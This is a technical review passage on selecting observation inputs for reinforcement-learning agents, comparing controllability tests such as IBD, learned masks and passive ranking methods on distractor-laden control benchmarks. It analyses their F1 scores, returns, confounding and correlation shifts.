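| CF-JEPA | keeps | keeps | assumes there is none | drops |
| Causal Dynamics Learning | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops |
| *Denoised MDPs*, main version | keeps | keeps | keeps | drops |
| *Denoised MDPs*, strict version | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
| IFactor | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
| CBM | keeps | drops | keeps | drops |
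| Learned mask | high weight | low weight | high weight | low weight |

Causal Dynamics Learning would discard a traffic light, and it keeps the wind only because the wind changes what the rudder and sails do. CBM keeps both the traffic light and the wind, but like IFactor, it would also keep the weather in the curtain example.

Wang, Du and colleagues used the main version of *Denoised MDPs* in their experiments, although it keeps everything that is controllable. The strict version matches their claim about the top left cell, but it took longer to train and sometimes performed worse.

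### Keeping the echo and dropping the target

An action-response test such as IBD would easily find Senapati and Hanna's twenty echoes, because random actions change far more from step to step than the actions in IBD's sinusoidal baseline. If an action varies between −1 and 1, successive random values differ by 0.67 on average, while a sine wave with a period of fifty steps changes by only 0.08 per step. A distractor proportional to the action shows the same eightfold difference, which the test would almost certainly detect with 80 trajectories per branch.

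On the reaching arm with forty distractors, a perfect test of controllability would therefore keep 26 of the 46 inputs: the six real measurements and the twenty echoes. Its F1 score would be 1 for identifying the inputs the agent controls, but only 0.375 for identifying the inputs the task needs, because precision would fall to 6/26.

IBD sets out to find the dimensions an agent can control, whether or not the task needs them, and Liu and colleagues score it accordingly. In their experiment with partly controllable dimensions, they drove each added dimension with a randomly chosen component of the action. They counted keeping these dimensions as a success, although the walking and running tasks did not need any of them.

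Dropping a needed input can do more harm than keeping an unneeded one, because training cannot restore the missing information. Suppose a target appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 if it moves to the same side. A policy that receives the target's position can earn 1 every time, while any policy without it averages 0.5. The agent's actions never affect where the target appears, so IBD would usually remove the target's position, the only input the agent needs. It would also remove the weather from the heating example, where the controller held the room temperature steady by offsetting the weather.

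A test based on reward can also miss the target if it scores each input alone. When the agent moves at random, it earns a reward of 1 on half of its tries whichever side the target is on, so the target and the reward have zero mutual information. Given the action, the target determines the reward, and the conditional mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. CBM would detect the target here because it predicts the reward from the action and all the variables together.

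A learned mask might drop the target, depending on which loss trains the mask. In SAC and TD3, the critic receives both the state and the action, so it can learn that the target matters. The critic in standard PPO receives only the state. Even under the best policy, its correct prediction is the same whichever side the target is on, so keeping the target would not reduce its loss. The actor's loss would supply the missing training signal. Senapati and Hanna suggest that variables useful to the critic also help the actor in many control tasks, which may explain why they saw little difference between the two losses.

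An input can also be useful without affecting anything. A barometer does not move the boat, but its reading helps the sailor prepare for approaching wind that nothing else on board measures, because regional air pressure affects both the reading and the wind. IBD would reject the barometer because the agent's actions do not change it, which is also why it correctly rejects a confounded distractor. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the hidden cause disturbs the actions during the probe but has no other effect on the task, so knowing it would not help the policy. When a hidden cause does affect the task, the agent may need a reading correlated with it, and a mask trained by reward could keep that reading.

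### Planning on the controllable part alone

CF-JEPA, the model by Byrd and colleagues, relies most heavily on controllability. It encodes each camera image as 192 numbers, of which 128 form the controllable part. An inverse dynamics loss trains the controllable part to encode the action, and an adversarial loss penalises any information about the action in the remaining 64 numbers.

Byrd and colleagues specify the task in a way that lets the planner ignore those 64 numbers. The agent receives a picture of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions that bring the controllable part of its predictions close to the controllable part of that picture. The agent does not have to find a target in the current image, because the goal picture already shows where the arm should be. A task with a moving target would be different, because the goal picture would go out of date.

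Byrd and colleagues assume that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. They write that they would need to extend the model to handle a person working next to the robot. Such a person, like the wind acting on the boat, can affect the robot without being under its control.

Their results also show that needed information can end up in the part that the planner ignores. On a block-pushing task, CF-JEPA succeeded in 78% of trials without distractors and in 87% with two coloured rectangles at the edge of the image. Byrd and colleagues argue that the training procedure forces both parts to carry information, so with nothing uncontrollable in the scene, some information about the block went into the ignored part. As evidence, they found that the controllable part predicted the block's position and angle better after training with distractors.

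### A mask that outlives the task

The main argument for a controllability mask is that it does not depend on the reward. An engineer can use the same mask to train a robot to walk and later to run, as long as the robot and its sensors stay the same. A mask trained by reward has to be learned again for each task. It also forms during the training it is supposed to help, so at the start every distractor still reaches the network at half strength.

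Liu and colleagues tested reuse across learning algorithms. They took the masks they had computed for SAC and gave them unchanged to TD3, with a hundred distractors:

| Return with TD3 | All inputs | IBD mask | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 142 | 734 | 781 |
| Cheetah | 67 | 356 | 425 |

They did not test reuse across tasks, though it follows from the definition, which does not mention reward.

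Wang, Wang and colleagues compared reusable and task-specific selections and found that the reusable one had drawbacks. For stacking blocks, Causal Dynamics Learning kept every movable block and all twenty distractors computed from the action, and the agent learned more slowly than with CBM's smaller selection. Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced all the irrelevant variables with noise that the agent had not seen in training. Policies trained with CBM or with the correct mask performed about as well as before, but the policy trained on everything controllable performed worse because some of its inputs now took unfamiliar values.

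Controllable distractions can also mislead an agent before it has any task. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested curiosity-driven agents in grid mazes with an added "noisy TV" whose random content depends on the agent's actions. The success rates of several established exploration methods dropped almost to zero.

An engineer can combine the two approaches by doing the reusable work first and the task-specific work afterwards. CBM learns one model of the dynamics, shares it between tasks, and adds a new reward model for each task. Similarly, an engineer using IBD could run the action test and then train a reward-based mask on the dimensions that pass. The mask could remove the echoes but could not recover the wind, which IBD would already have discarded.

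It would be safer to treat the action test's result as a label than as a final decision. The engineer could keep any input known to carry a command or target, then check whether each remaining uncontrollable input helps predict the reward or the next values of the controllable ones. These checks correspond to the conditions that Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez set for dropping exogenous variables. They would have to rely on passive data, because the engineer can't randomise uncontrollable inputs such as wind.

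### Distractors that the learned mask has not faced

Senapati and Hanna's distractors are easier to recognise than many real ones. Twenty of them take an unrelated value at every step, whereas joint angles change smoothly. The other twenty repeat information about the action. None has the scale and rhythm of a real joint reading, and none shares a hidden cause with the actions, as some of Liu and colleagues' distractors do. The good results therefore don't show how well a learned mask would work with distractors that are harder to recognise.

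A distractor that tracks elapsed time, such as a smooth ramp, could be especially difficult for a mask trained by the critic. The arm earns no reward while it swings towards the target and 1 per step once it arrives, so elapsed time helps predict future reward. A critic that has fully learned how the arm moves does not need the ramp. But early in training, the ramp may be easier to use than the arm's two angles and two velocities, and the mask could raise the ramp's weight before the critic has learned to use those better inputs. Because weights near 1 change slowly, the mistake would then persist. This is a conjecture, which Liu and colleagues' reward-like distractors would test directly.

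The learned mask also needs some reward to learn from. If an agent never earns any, its return is zero in every state, and the critic can predict that without any inputs, so the reward gives no guidance about which weights to raise. IBD does not have this problem. On a hopping robot with fifty distractors, Liu and colleagues obtained a mask with an F1 score of 0.84, even though SAC earned a return of only about 6 with that mask and no more with the correct one. The mask did not help the robot hop, but the engineer could still use it if a better way of exploring became available.

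The published returns do not show which method is better. Liu and colleagues trained SAC for 300,000 steps, Senapati and Hanna trained it for a million, and the two studies used different distractors. Liu and colleagues had no learned mask among their baselines, Senapati and Hanna had no action test, and neither paper cites the other. A direct comparison would need a single task with echoes of the action, imitations of joint readings and distractors with a hidden cause. It would also need at least one input, such as a moving target, that the agent cannot influence but has to follow.

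## Is confounding what defeats the passive methods?

Liu and colleagues compared IBD with passive methods on simulated robots and attributed most of the passive methods' errors to confounding. In their experiments, a hidden cause that acts on both the actions and the distractors ruins a ranking by mutual information. But several passive methods select dimensions badly even without a hidden cause. Those errors more likely come from inaccurate models and from scores that do not measure controllability.

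### Six tasks and four kinds of distractor

The benchmark uses six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The walker has 24 original measurements, the cheetah 17, the hopper 15, a finger that spins an object 9, the robot arm 6, and a cart that swings up a pole 5. Liu and colleagues tested the walker, the cheetah and the arm with 6, 50 and 100 distractors and the other three tasks with 50, which makes twelve settings. The mix of distractors depends on the difficulty:

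| Kind of distractor | Easy (6) | Medium (50) | Hard (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drifts | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Oscillations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Imitations of joint readings | 0 | 28 | 60 |
| Signals that track episode time | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The random drifts and the imitations are both Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes, which wander at random but tend to return to their average.

An imitation moves like a joint but has no connection with any joint or action, so its exact mutual information with the actions is zero and it is not confounded. The same is true of the random drifts, and of the oscillations unless they and the actions start every episode at the same point in their cycles. In the medium setting, only the six signals that track time are likely to share a cause with the actions. Liu and colleagues use "confounded" more loosely. They applied the term "confounded distractors" to both wrong inputs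 that inverse dynamics selected for the arm in the medium setting, though this part of the benchmark has no hidden process.

### How good is an F1 score of 0.5?

Liu and colleagues gave each passive method the number of original measurements in the task, and the method kept that many dimensions. A distractor therefore takes the place of each missed measurement, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. An F1 score of 0.5 means that half of the chosen dimensions are original measurements.

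If the same number of inputs were chosen at random, the expected score would be the fraction of all inputs that are original. With fifty distractors, that is 0.32 for the walker, 0.25 for the cheetah and 0.11 for the arm, or 0.23 on average. A score of 0.5 is much better than chance, but it means that half of the inputs in the mask are still distractors.

IBD did not receive the correct number of measurements to select. Across the twelve settings, it averaged 0.96 precision, 0.94 recall and 0.95 F1. Knowing the number also has a drawback, because it forces a method to select that many measurements. IBD can leave out a measurement with a weak response without selecting a distractor instead.

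Liu and colleagues also report the accuracy of multistep inverse dynamics in four settings. They ranked each dimension by how much the model's error in predicting the action grew when they removed that dimension:

| Setting | Random choice | Inverse dynamics | IBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 50 distractors | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Walker, 100 distractors | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Robot arm, 50 distractors | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
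| Finger, 50 distractors | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.98 |

A passive method thus came close to IBD on two of the four, including one with a hundred distractors. It did much worse on the arm and the finger, even though they had the same kinds of distractors.

### Switching the hidden process on and off

To test confounding directly, Liu and colleagues added a hidden process that changes slowly from step to step. It can influence the actions, some of the distractors, both or neither, and it is a common cause only when it influences both. They ran all four combinations on the walker, the cheetah and the arm with five random seeds each, which makes fifteen runs per combination. Each task had fifty distractors.

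With neither link switched on, the average F1 scores were:

| Method | F1 without confounding |
|---|---|
| IBD | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.870 |
| Gradient attribution | 0.563 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.498 |
| Variance | 0.329 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0.228 |

Switching on both links reduced mutual information's score from 0.919 to 0.403 and inverse dynamics' score from 0.870 to 0.733. IBD stayed between 0.934 and 0.949 in all four combinations, as its theory predicts. This is good evidence that confounding can defeat a passive ranking, because the experimenters changed only the links, not the tasks or the number of distractors.

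IBD included a few confounded dimensions in its masks, an average of 0.23 per run, or about fourteen in all sixty runs. The masks contained about 1.5 distractors per run, so the hidden process did not drive most of them. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in place of the Welch test, the average number of confounded dimensions was 0.07 per run, or about four in sixty runs.

Mutual information is more sensitive than inverse dynamics, possibly because it scores each distractor separately, so ten noisy copies of the hidden process all get high scores. Inverse dynamics measures what the network loses when one input is removed, and the nine remaining copies can make up for the missing one.

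The earlier Gaussian construction shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a model has to predict the action from confounded distractors alone, and the action and each distractor equal the hidden cause plus noise of variance 0.1. Removing the only distractor raises the squared error from 0.19 to 1.1, but removing one of ten raises it only from 0.110 to 0.111. Adding more confounded distractors could thus make each of them less likely to enter the mask.

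The result for the arm fits this account. Inverse dynamics selected no confounded dimensions there, but its F1 score was only 0.667 because two of its six choices were distractors unconnected to the hidden process. It scored the same in the main benchmark, so confounding is a poor explanation for the error.

Redundancy among the arm's real measurements may explain the passive methods' failure better than confounding does. The target stays still during an episode, so any change in the offset between fingertip and target follows from the change in the joint angles. A network that has the angles loses little when one of the offsets is removed. The offset then gets a low score, and because the method has to choose six dimensions, a distractor can take its place.

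### Why some masks are poor without confounding

Three of the methods were already inaccurate when the hidden process was disconnected. Conditional mutual information is the most surprising of them, because in theory it should work well here. Once the current observation is known, the action doesn't help predict an independent distractor, so the distractor's exact score is zero.

The time step may be the reason. A torque changes a joint's velocity first, and the new velocity then changes the angle. If a step lasts h seconds and the torque changes the velocity by Δv, the angle changes by about hΔv within that step. With h = 0.02, the change in angle (in radians) is about a fiftieth of the change in velocity (in radians per second).

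An exact calculation would still detect this small effect, because the simulator's physics contains no noise. Liu and colleagues, however, estimated the score with a small neural network, which had two layers of 64 units and learned from 200 trajectories of 200 steps. A network's prediction errors act like noise. If the action changes the next value with standard deviation b and the network's error has standard deviation e, the action can add only about

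½ ln(1 + b²/e²)

nats. That is 0.35 nats when b equals e, but 0.0002 when b is fifty times smaller. Errors from overfitting can easily exceed 0.0002 nats, so the angle could rank below a distractor.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Velocities make up 9 of the walker's 24 measurements, 9 of the cheetah's 17 and 2 of the arm's 6. A selector that chose every velocity and filled the remaining places at random would have an average F1 score of 0.499, and conditional mutual information scored 0.498. The close match may be a coincidence. Checking which dimensions the method chose would be a simple way to test the explanation.

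The time step could also affect gradient attribution, which trains a similar forward model and measures how strongly each predicted value responds to a small change in the action. Unless the analyst first rescales the dimensions, an angle's response will look about fifty times weaker than a velocity's. In the main benchmark, gradient attribution had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.50 on the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it. They suggest that the model treats the actions as influencing the imitations because the imitations vary together with the real state. Independent imitations can vary with the real state only by chance in a finite log, so for them this is an estimation error.

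Variance did little better than a random choice. Most of the distractors it admitted had no link to the hidden process, which is unsurprising because the score ignores the actions. The scale of the imitations probably made things worse. Liu and colleagues set it by the formula

σ = 0.5 + 0.05 × (number of original measurements)

which gives 1.7 for the walker and 0.8 for the arm. Fourteen of the walker's measurements are entries of rotation matrices, which describe how its body parts are oriented. These numbers lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 1. If σ is the typical standard deviation of an imitation, most of the 28 imitations would outrank all fourteen. The imitations therefore match the walker's readings less closely than their description suggests, and a better match would bring variance closer to chance, not to the correct mask.

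### Would more data help?

These errors call for different remedies. Tigas, Annadani and colleagues distinguish limited data from non-identifiability, two difficulties in discovering causes from data. A quantity is identifiable if the exact distribution of the data determines its value. Otherwise, two different causal systems can produce the same distribution, and we could not tell which is real even from an infinitely long log.

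| Problem | Example in the benchmark | Longer log or better model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: a hidden cause links action and distractor | Mutual information with both links on | Does not help if the cause stays hidden | Help |
| Estimation: the exact score would be right, but the estimate is wrong | Conditional mutual information with neither link on | Can help | May help |
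| Wrong quantity: the exact score does not measure controllability | Variance | Does not help | Do not help |

Conditional mutual information also has an identification problem when a hidden cause persists, as the earlier Gaussian example showed. But a method that gets half of its choices wrong without confounding is poorly suited to measuring how much worse confounding makes the results.

Improving the forward models may also take more than a longer log. They receive all the distractors as inputs, so the distractors can interfere with the method meant to remove them. If neural networks behave like the linear regression that Senapati and Hanna analysed, a forward model given a fixed amount of training could remain inaccurate however long the log is. Training for longer, or giving the model its own trainable mask, might then help more than recording more trajectories.

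One small network with a one-step horizon estimated the conditional score badly on these tasks, but this does not show that conditioning on the state is a bad idea. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius obtained accurate results with a similar score, although they asked when an arm could influence an object they had named in advance, which is easier than sorting seventy inputs.

### Two puzzles about mutual information

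Mutual information dropped to 0.724 when the hidden process drove only the actions. The process did not drive the distractors in that condition, so it was not a common cause of the two. Almost two fifths of the total drop from 0.919 to 0.403 therefore occurred without confounding.

One possible reason is that slow signals often correlate by chance. Suppose two independent signals have step-to-step correlations of ρ₁ and ρ₂, which fade geometrically over longer delays. In a log of n steps, the variance of their measured correlation is approximately

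(1/n) × (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ρ₂)

If both step-to-step correlations are 0.95, the second factor is 19.5, so 40,000 steps are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. If the actions change faster, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.8. A slowly changing push on the actions can therefore increase chance correlations between the actions and slow distractors, even though nothing connects them.

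The choice of mutual information estimator can turn this into a ranking error. Liu and colleagues do not name theirs. A common one sorts each variable into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs. With twenty bins per variable, it overestimates the mutual information of independent variables by about 361/(2n) nats, where n is the number of independent steps. That is 0.0045 nats for 40,000 steps but 0.09 nats for 2,000. The overestimate would therefore be larger for a slowly drifting distractor than for a real measurement that changes quickly.

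The hidden push could also weaken the scores of the real measurements. If the log contains the action the controller chose, and the push is added afterwards, the push acts as noise between the recorded action and the robot's response. Recording the action the robot executed would avoid this. Both explanations are conjectures, but neither involves confounding.

The other puzzle is that mutual information chose well in the two-by-two experiment without confounding, with an F1 score of 0.919 averaged over three tasks, but seems to have chosen badly in the main benchmark, which has no hidden process either. With fifty distractors on the arm, an agent using mutual information's mask earned an average return of 12, compared with 925 for the correct mask. The average F1 score could be high even if the arm's mask was bad, but returns on the walker and the cheetah were also close to zero or far below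 the correct mask's.

The six signals that track time in the medium setting can explain only part of this. If they took the top six places and every other dimension had its exact score, the mask would still contain 18 of the walker's 24 measurements and 11 of the cheetah's 17. Of these three tasks, only the arm has a mask small enough for them to fill. The easy setting has no such signals, yet the arm's return with the mutual information mask was 197, far below 925.

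The two experiments may have used different logs. A trained controller's actions tend to change systematically during an episode, while a sinusoidal controller's actions repeat, so the same distractor can have different mutual information with each controller's actions. The F1 scores from the two-by-two experiment therefore may not match mask accuracy in the main benchmark. Publishing each run's chosen dimensions and the policy that produced its log would show whether the masks or the later training caused the poor results.

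### The missing comparison

Unlike the passive methods, IBD collects data with random actions and compares the movement of each dimension between two sets of trajectories. Liu and colleagues always change the data and the test together, so their results do not show how much of IBD's advantage comes from each.

The passive scores still need to be computed on the random trajectories. This would need no new simulation, because every IBD run already includes 80 trajectories with uniformly random actions. In those trajectories, the exact mutual information between the actions and every distractor is zero, whatever the hidden process does. If mutual information then matched IBD, most of IBD's advantage would be due to its data. If conditional mutual information still missed the joint angles, the problem would be how it measures the response.

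Random actions would improve the passive scores even if they removed no hidden cause, because each action is independent of the one before. This makes ρ₁ = 0, which reduces the factor of 19.5 in the formula for chance correlations to 1. So a higher score on random data would not prove that confounding caused the earlier errors.

An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording the controller's actions in one trajectory and replaying them in another. The replayed actions would still change slowly, but they would not respond to the hidden process in the new trajectory. If the passive methods did better on the replay than on the original log, the improvement would come from breaking the link with the hidden process or from removing the controller's feedback. If they did better still on uniformly random actions, the further improvement would come from those actions' faster changes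 and wider range. The replay would work best with a controller that reacts only weakly to what it observes, as IBD's default probe does, because a robot that needs feedback to balance would fall over.

Another check needs only an existing log. The analyst can pair the observations from each trajectory with the actions from a different one and compute the mutual information again. Actions in one trajectory cannot affect observations in another, so the new score shows how much of the original score comes from chance, the estimator's bias and the shared clock. If a dimension scores no higher with the actions from its own trajectory, the check gives no evidence that it responds to them. If it scores higher, the cause could be a real effect or a hidden process specific to that trajectory, and the analyst would have to set the actions from outside to distinguish the two.

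## What a wrong selection costs the learner

An F1 score weights all mistakes equally, but a learner can do without some measurements and not others. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained agents with each mask and compared their returns. Unless noted otherwise, they used SAC for 300,000 steps, with five random seeds per setting.

### Returns with and without a mask

These are the average returns on six tasks with fifty distractors:

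| Task | All inputs | Mutual information | Variance | Conditional mutual information | IBD | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 12 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 929 | 925 |
| Cheetah | 113 | 38 | 62 | 70 | 479 | 472 |
| Finger | 365 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 587 | 775 |
| Cartpole | 725 | 78 | 83 | 161 | 834 | 821 |
| Walker | 902 | 129 | 84 | 220 | 792 | 785 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the right mask, the learner succeeds on the arm, where it otherwise fails, and its return on the cheetah roughly quadruples. The passive masks do not help on any task, and on four of the six they are clearly worse than no mask. Gradient attribution is no better, with returns of 5 on the arm, 56 on the cartpole and 62 on the finger.

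IBD's returns were well below those of the correct mask only on the finger task. That gap could be chance, because the returns had standard deviations of about 180 over five runs. IBD's finger masks contained all nine real measurements, and their average precision of 0.96 suggests that about two of the five masks also contained a single distractor.

On the walker with fifty distractors, the agent with all 74 inputs beat even the agent with the correct mask. The difference is only about two standard errors, so it may be chance. Liu and colleagues report a single result for the correct mask and compare it with the results for 6, 50 and 100 distractors. IBD's average was higher in all three cases, even though its masks missed 8% to 15% of the real measurements, so the result for the correct mask was probably a little low. Either way, the agent did not need a mask on the walker with fifty distractors.

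The hopper failed even with the correct mask, which Liu and colleagues attribute to exploration.

One proposed diagnosis compares an agent that receives all inputs with one that receives only those in the correct mask. Selection is unnecessary if the two do equally well, and worthwhile if the agent with the correct mask does much better. If both fail, the engineer should look at exploration or the reward design. On a real machine, however, nobody knows the correct mask. An engineer who gets low returns both with all inputs and with IBD's mask cannot tell whether exploration is too hard or the mask has removed something the task needs, such as the position of a target.

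### How the damage grows

Liu and colleagues varied the number of distractors on three tasks:

| Task and inputs | 6 distractors | 50 distractors | 100 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, all inputs | 857 | 902 | 414 |
| Walker, IBD | 854 | 792 | 842 |
| Cheetah, all inputs | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| Cheetah, IBD | 429 | 479 | 436 |
| Robot arm, all inputs | 748 | 12 | 8 |
| Robot arm, IBD | 939 | 929 | 907 |

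The walker has 24 real measurements and tolerates fifty distractors, while the arm has six and does not. This suggested to Liu and colleagues that the ratio of distractors to real measurements matters more than the number of distractors. They ran a denser series on the same tasks, with up to 150 distractors and three seeds per setting, and fitted a power law to the 13 settings with at least as many distractors as real measurements:

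(return with all inputs) / (return with correct mask) ∝ (distractors / real measurements)^(−1.71)

According to this fit, doubling the ratio divides the return by 3.3. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 1.08 to 2.23, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1 to 4.7. The exponent for IBD was 0.002, so its return hardly changed.

The contrast between 1.71 and 0.002 is convincing, but the power law predicts individual tasks poorly. The fitted curve falls to half the correct mask's return at a ratio of about 1.7, yet the walker lost nothing at 2.1. The cartpole, which was not part of the fit, is a stronger counterexample. It has fifty distractors and five real measurements, a ratio of 10. The curve predicts about 2% of the correct mask's return at that ratio, but the agent earned 88%. One possible reason is that the cartpole has the same goal in every episode, whereas the arm has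 to find a new target each time.

The same masks also helped TD3. On the walker with a hundred distractors, IBD's mask multiplied TD3's return by five and SAC's by two. Liu and colleagues suggest that TD3 is more sensitive to irrelevant inputs because it lacks SAC's bonus for varied actions. But on the cheetah, SAC gained more, with its return multiplied by about seven and TD3's by about five. The benefit is therefore not specific to SAC, but these results give little reason to think that TD3 needs a mask more than SAC does.

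### Two distractors added, or two measurements lost?

With the mask from multistep inverse dynamics, the arm's return was 28, compared with 929 for IBD. Two of the six selected inputs were distractors, and Liu and colleagues write that "this small leakage" reduced the return. But the method had to select exactly six inputs, so the agent also lacked two of the six real measurements.

Their other results for the arm help to separate the two effects:

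| What the agent received | Return |
|---|---|
| Six real measurements | 925 |
| Six real measurements and about one distractor (IBD's mask, chosen from 106 inputs) | 907 |
| Six real measurements and six distractors | 748 |
| Four real measurements and two distractors (inverse dynamics) | 28 |
| Six real measurements and fifty distractors | 12 |

The agent tolerated a few distractors when it had all six real measurements, so two distractors alone probably did not reduce the return to 28. Those two might have been unusually harmful, since the six distractors in the third row were only random drifts and oscillations, not imitations of joint readings. But sixty of the hundred distractors used for the second row were imitations, and letting in about one of the hundred reduced the return very little.

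The variance ranking gives more direct evidence that omitting measurements can by itself lower the return. With six distractors, the ranking's mask kept six of the twelve inputs, and the agent using it earned a return of 4, compared with 748 for the agent with all twelve. The agent with all twelve also received every distractor in the mask, so the missing measurements can explain the drop but the distractors cannot.

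Mutual information gave an average return of 197 in the same setting, with a standard deviation of 375. One run near 900 and four near zero would produce those numbers, so only one mask may have included the inputs needed to control the arm. The same argument applies to the cartpole, where all three passive masks in the first table gave far lower returns than the full set of inputs. It also applies to inverse dynamics on the finger, where more than half of the chosen inputs were wrong and the return was below the 365 achieved without a mask.

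How much an omission hurts performance depends on what is missing. Without the offset to the target, an arm's policy has no information about where to reach, and it scores only when the arm happens to cross the target. Inverse dynamics may have dropped this offset, which is largely redundant for recovering the action. Omissions hurt the walker less. With a hundred distractors, IBD's masks lacked an average of three or four of the walker's 24 measurements, yet the agent scored 842. Fourteen of those measurements describe only seven angles, so others can often make up for a missing one.

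Liu and colleagues do not name the two measurements that inverse dynamics dropped from the arm. A small experiment could settle the question by varying omission and leakage separately:

| | Without the two distractors | With the two distractors |
|---|---|---|
| All six real measurements | 925 | untested |
| The four that inverse dynamics kept | untested | 28 |

If only leakage lowers the return, the return will be low in the upper right cell and high in the lower left. If only omission does, the pattern will be reversed. If both returns are low, either mistake alone is enough to lower the return. The network would be the same size in all four cells. Five seeds for each untested cell would take about four and a half hours on one processor core.

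### Why unlimited data may not help

Omission cannot explain why the arm fails with all fifty-six inputs, since none of the real measurements is missing. Limited data is one possible reason, but Senapati and Hanna's linear regression shows how distractors can slow learning even without sampling error. The quantity to predict is

Y = mX + c

where X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The distractor D is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X. The model predicts w₀ + w₁X + w₂D, so the correct weights are c, m and 0. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. With a step size of α and exact averages over the distribution, the updates are

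w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ − c + w₂/2)

w₁ ← w₁ − α(w₁ − m)

w₂ ← w₂ − α((w₀ − c)/2 + w₂/3)

The 1/2 is the mean of D and the 1/3 is the mean of D². Without the distractor, the error in w₀ would shrink by a fraction α at every step. With it, w₀ and w₂ affect each other. If w₀ is too low, increasing w₂ can make up for part of the shortfall, because D is positive on average. The weights are then slow to correct, because once they nearly compensate for each other, the remaining errors are small and so are the updates.

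The slowest mode of the two coupled equations is a combination of errors that shrinks by a fraction 0.066α per step, about 15 times slower than without the distractor. With the step size of 0.01 that Senapati and Hanna used in their simulations, halving this error takes about 1,050 steps instead of 69. The weight w₁ converges as fast as before, so the distractor delays learning the constant but not the effect of the real input.

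The delay depends on the distractor's mean. If D has mean μ and mean square q, the two equations become

w₀ ← w₀ − α(w₀ − c + μw₂)

w₂ ← w₂ − α(μ(w₀ − c) + qw₂)

Subtracting 1/2 from D makes μ zero, so neither weight appears in the other's update and w₀ converges as if the distractor were absent. A distractor weight that starts at zero stays there, but one that starts elsewhere shrinks by only a fraction α/12 of its value per step, because the centred distractor has a variance of 1/12. Dividing the centred D by its standard deviation makes q equal to 1, which removes this delay.

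In this example, standardising the inputs therefore solves the problem without a mask. The distractors in Senapati and Hanna's control tasks also had random offsets, so comparing the learned mask with standardised inputs would show how much of the mask's advantage comes from correcting for those offsets.

The mask does not always suppress the distractor from the start. With a mask weight σ on D, the mask's parameter φ₂ changes by

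−α w₂σ(1 − σ)((w₀ − c)/2 + σw₂/3)

If w₂ is positive while w₀ is still far below c, this change is positive and the mask lets more of the distractor through. Later, as w₀ approaches c, the change becomes negative and the mask closes. In fifty simulated runs, the model with the mask still converged faster than the one without.

Even with centred inputs, learning is slow when the distractor is correlated with a real input. If X and D are standardised and have a correlation of r, the slowest error in the weights shrinks by a fraction (1 − r)α per step. When r is 0.9, that is ten times slower than with uncorrelated inputs. This error gives X too little weight and D too much. Because the two inputs usually move together, the predictions are still nearly right, and such small prediction errors correct the weights slowly. If training stops early, the model will still rely on D.

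### When the correlation changes

Reliance on a correlated input may do no harm until the correlation changes. Liu and colleagues did not change how the distractors behaved between training and evaluation, so their returns do not measure this risk. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, built eight driving and robot-arm tasks to study it. They trained SAC while two features of the scene were correlated, then reversed or otherwise changed the relationship. In the table, 1 is SAC's return before the change:

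| Task | Correlation during training | SAC after the change | RSC-SAC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | Green cubes on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Drive in traffic | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Wipe a table | The shape of the dirt indicates the position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Open a door | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | 0.08 | 0.61 |

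The paper's own method, RSC-SAC, breaks up correlations in the training data. In some of the recorded states, it replaces one number with the value from another state that differs as much as possible in that number and as little as possible in the rest. A learned causal model then predicts the next state and the reward. Adding random noise to the states instead did not help. On the cube task, the return with Gaussian noise was 0.31, lower than for ordinary SAC.

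SAC did almost as badly on another driving task, with a return of 0.13, but that result is weaker evidence about correlations because the traffic's behaviour had changed as well: the other driver switched from accelerating to braking.

Observation selection could fix the cube task, where the robot does not need the colour, but not the door task, where the policy needs both the position of the door and the height of the handle. Ding and colleagues penalised large weights in the networks' first layer to discourage the use of unnecessary inputs. The penalty similarly made SAC more robust when one of the correlated features was irrelevant, but not when the task needed both.

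A correlation can harm the learner even before it changes. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on camera images of robots with two body types, each of which required a different policy. One type was blue in 95% of episodes and the other was green in 95%. An agent could therefore usually identify the body by its colour, but would use the wrong policy in the remaining 5% of episodes. On the cartpole, SVEA, a version of SAC designed for images, did poorly with every combination of body and colour, and worst with the rare ones.

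When the colours were reversed on the cartpole, SVEA had a return of 233, while CMID, Dunion and colleagues' method, had a return of 746. CMID trains the image encoder so that each number in the encoding carries as little information as possible about the others, given that number's previous value and the last action. Across four tasks and two kinds of change, CMID raised the return immediately after the change by an average of 77%. As Dunion and colleagues strengthened the correlation on the cartpole, SVEA performed worse, while CMID remained reliable until the correlation reached 0.99.

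IBD would not solve this problem even if colour and pole length were separate observation dimensions, because it would drop both.

*DSAP*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), estimates how much a wrong selection reduces success under new conditions. Their agent uses a learned causal graph to filter its observations. After training on cubes, it succeeded in 94.6% of attempts to lift a sphere. With a deliberately wrong graph, success fell to 77.4%, still above the 69.6% it achieved with no filtering. The test changed the object's shape as well as any correlations, so the drop may have more than one cause.

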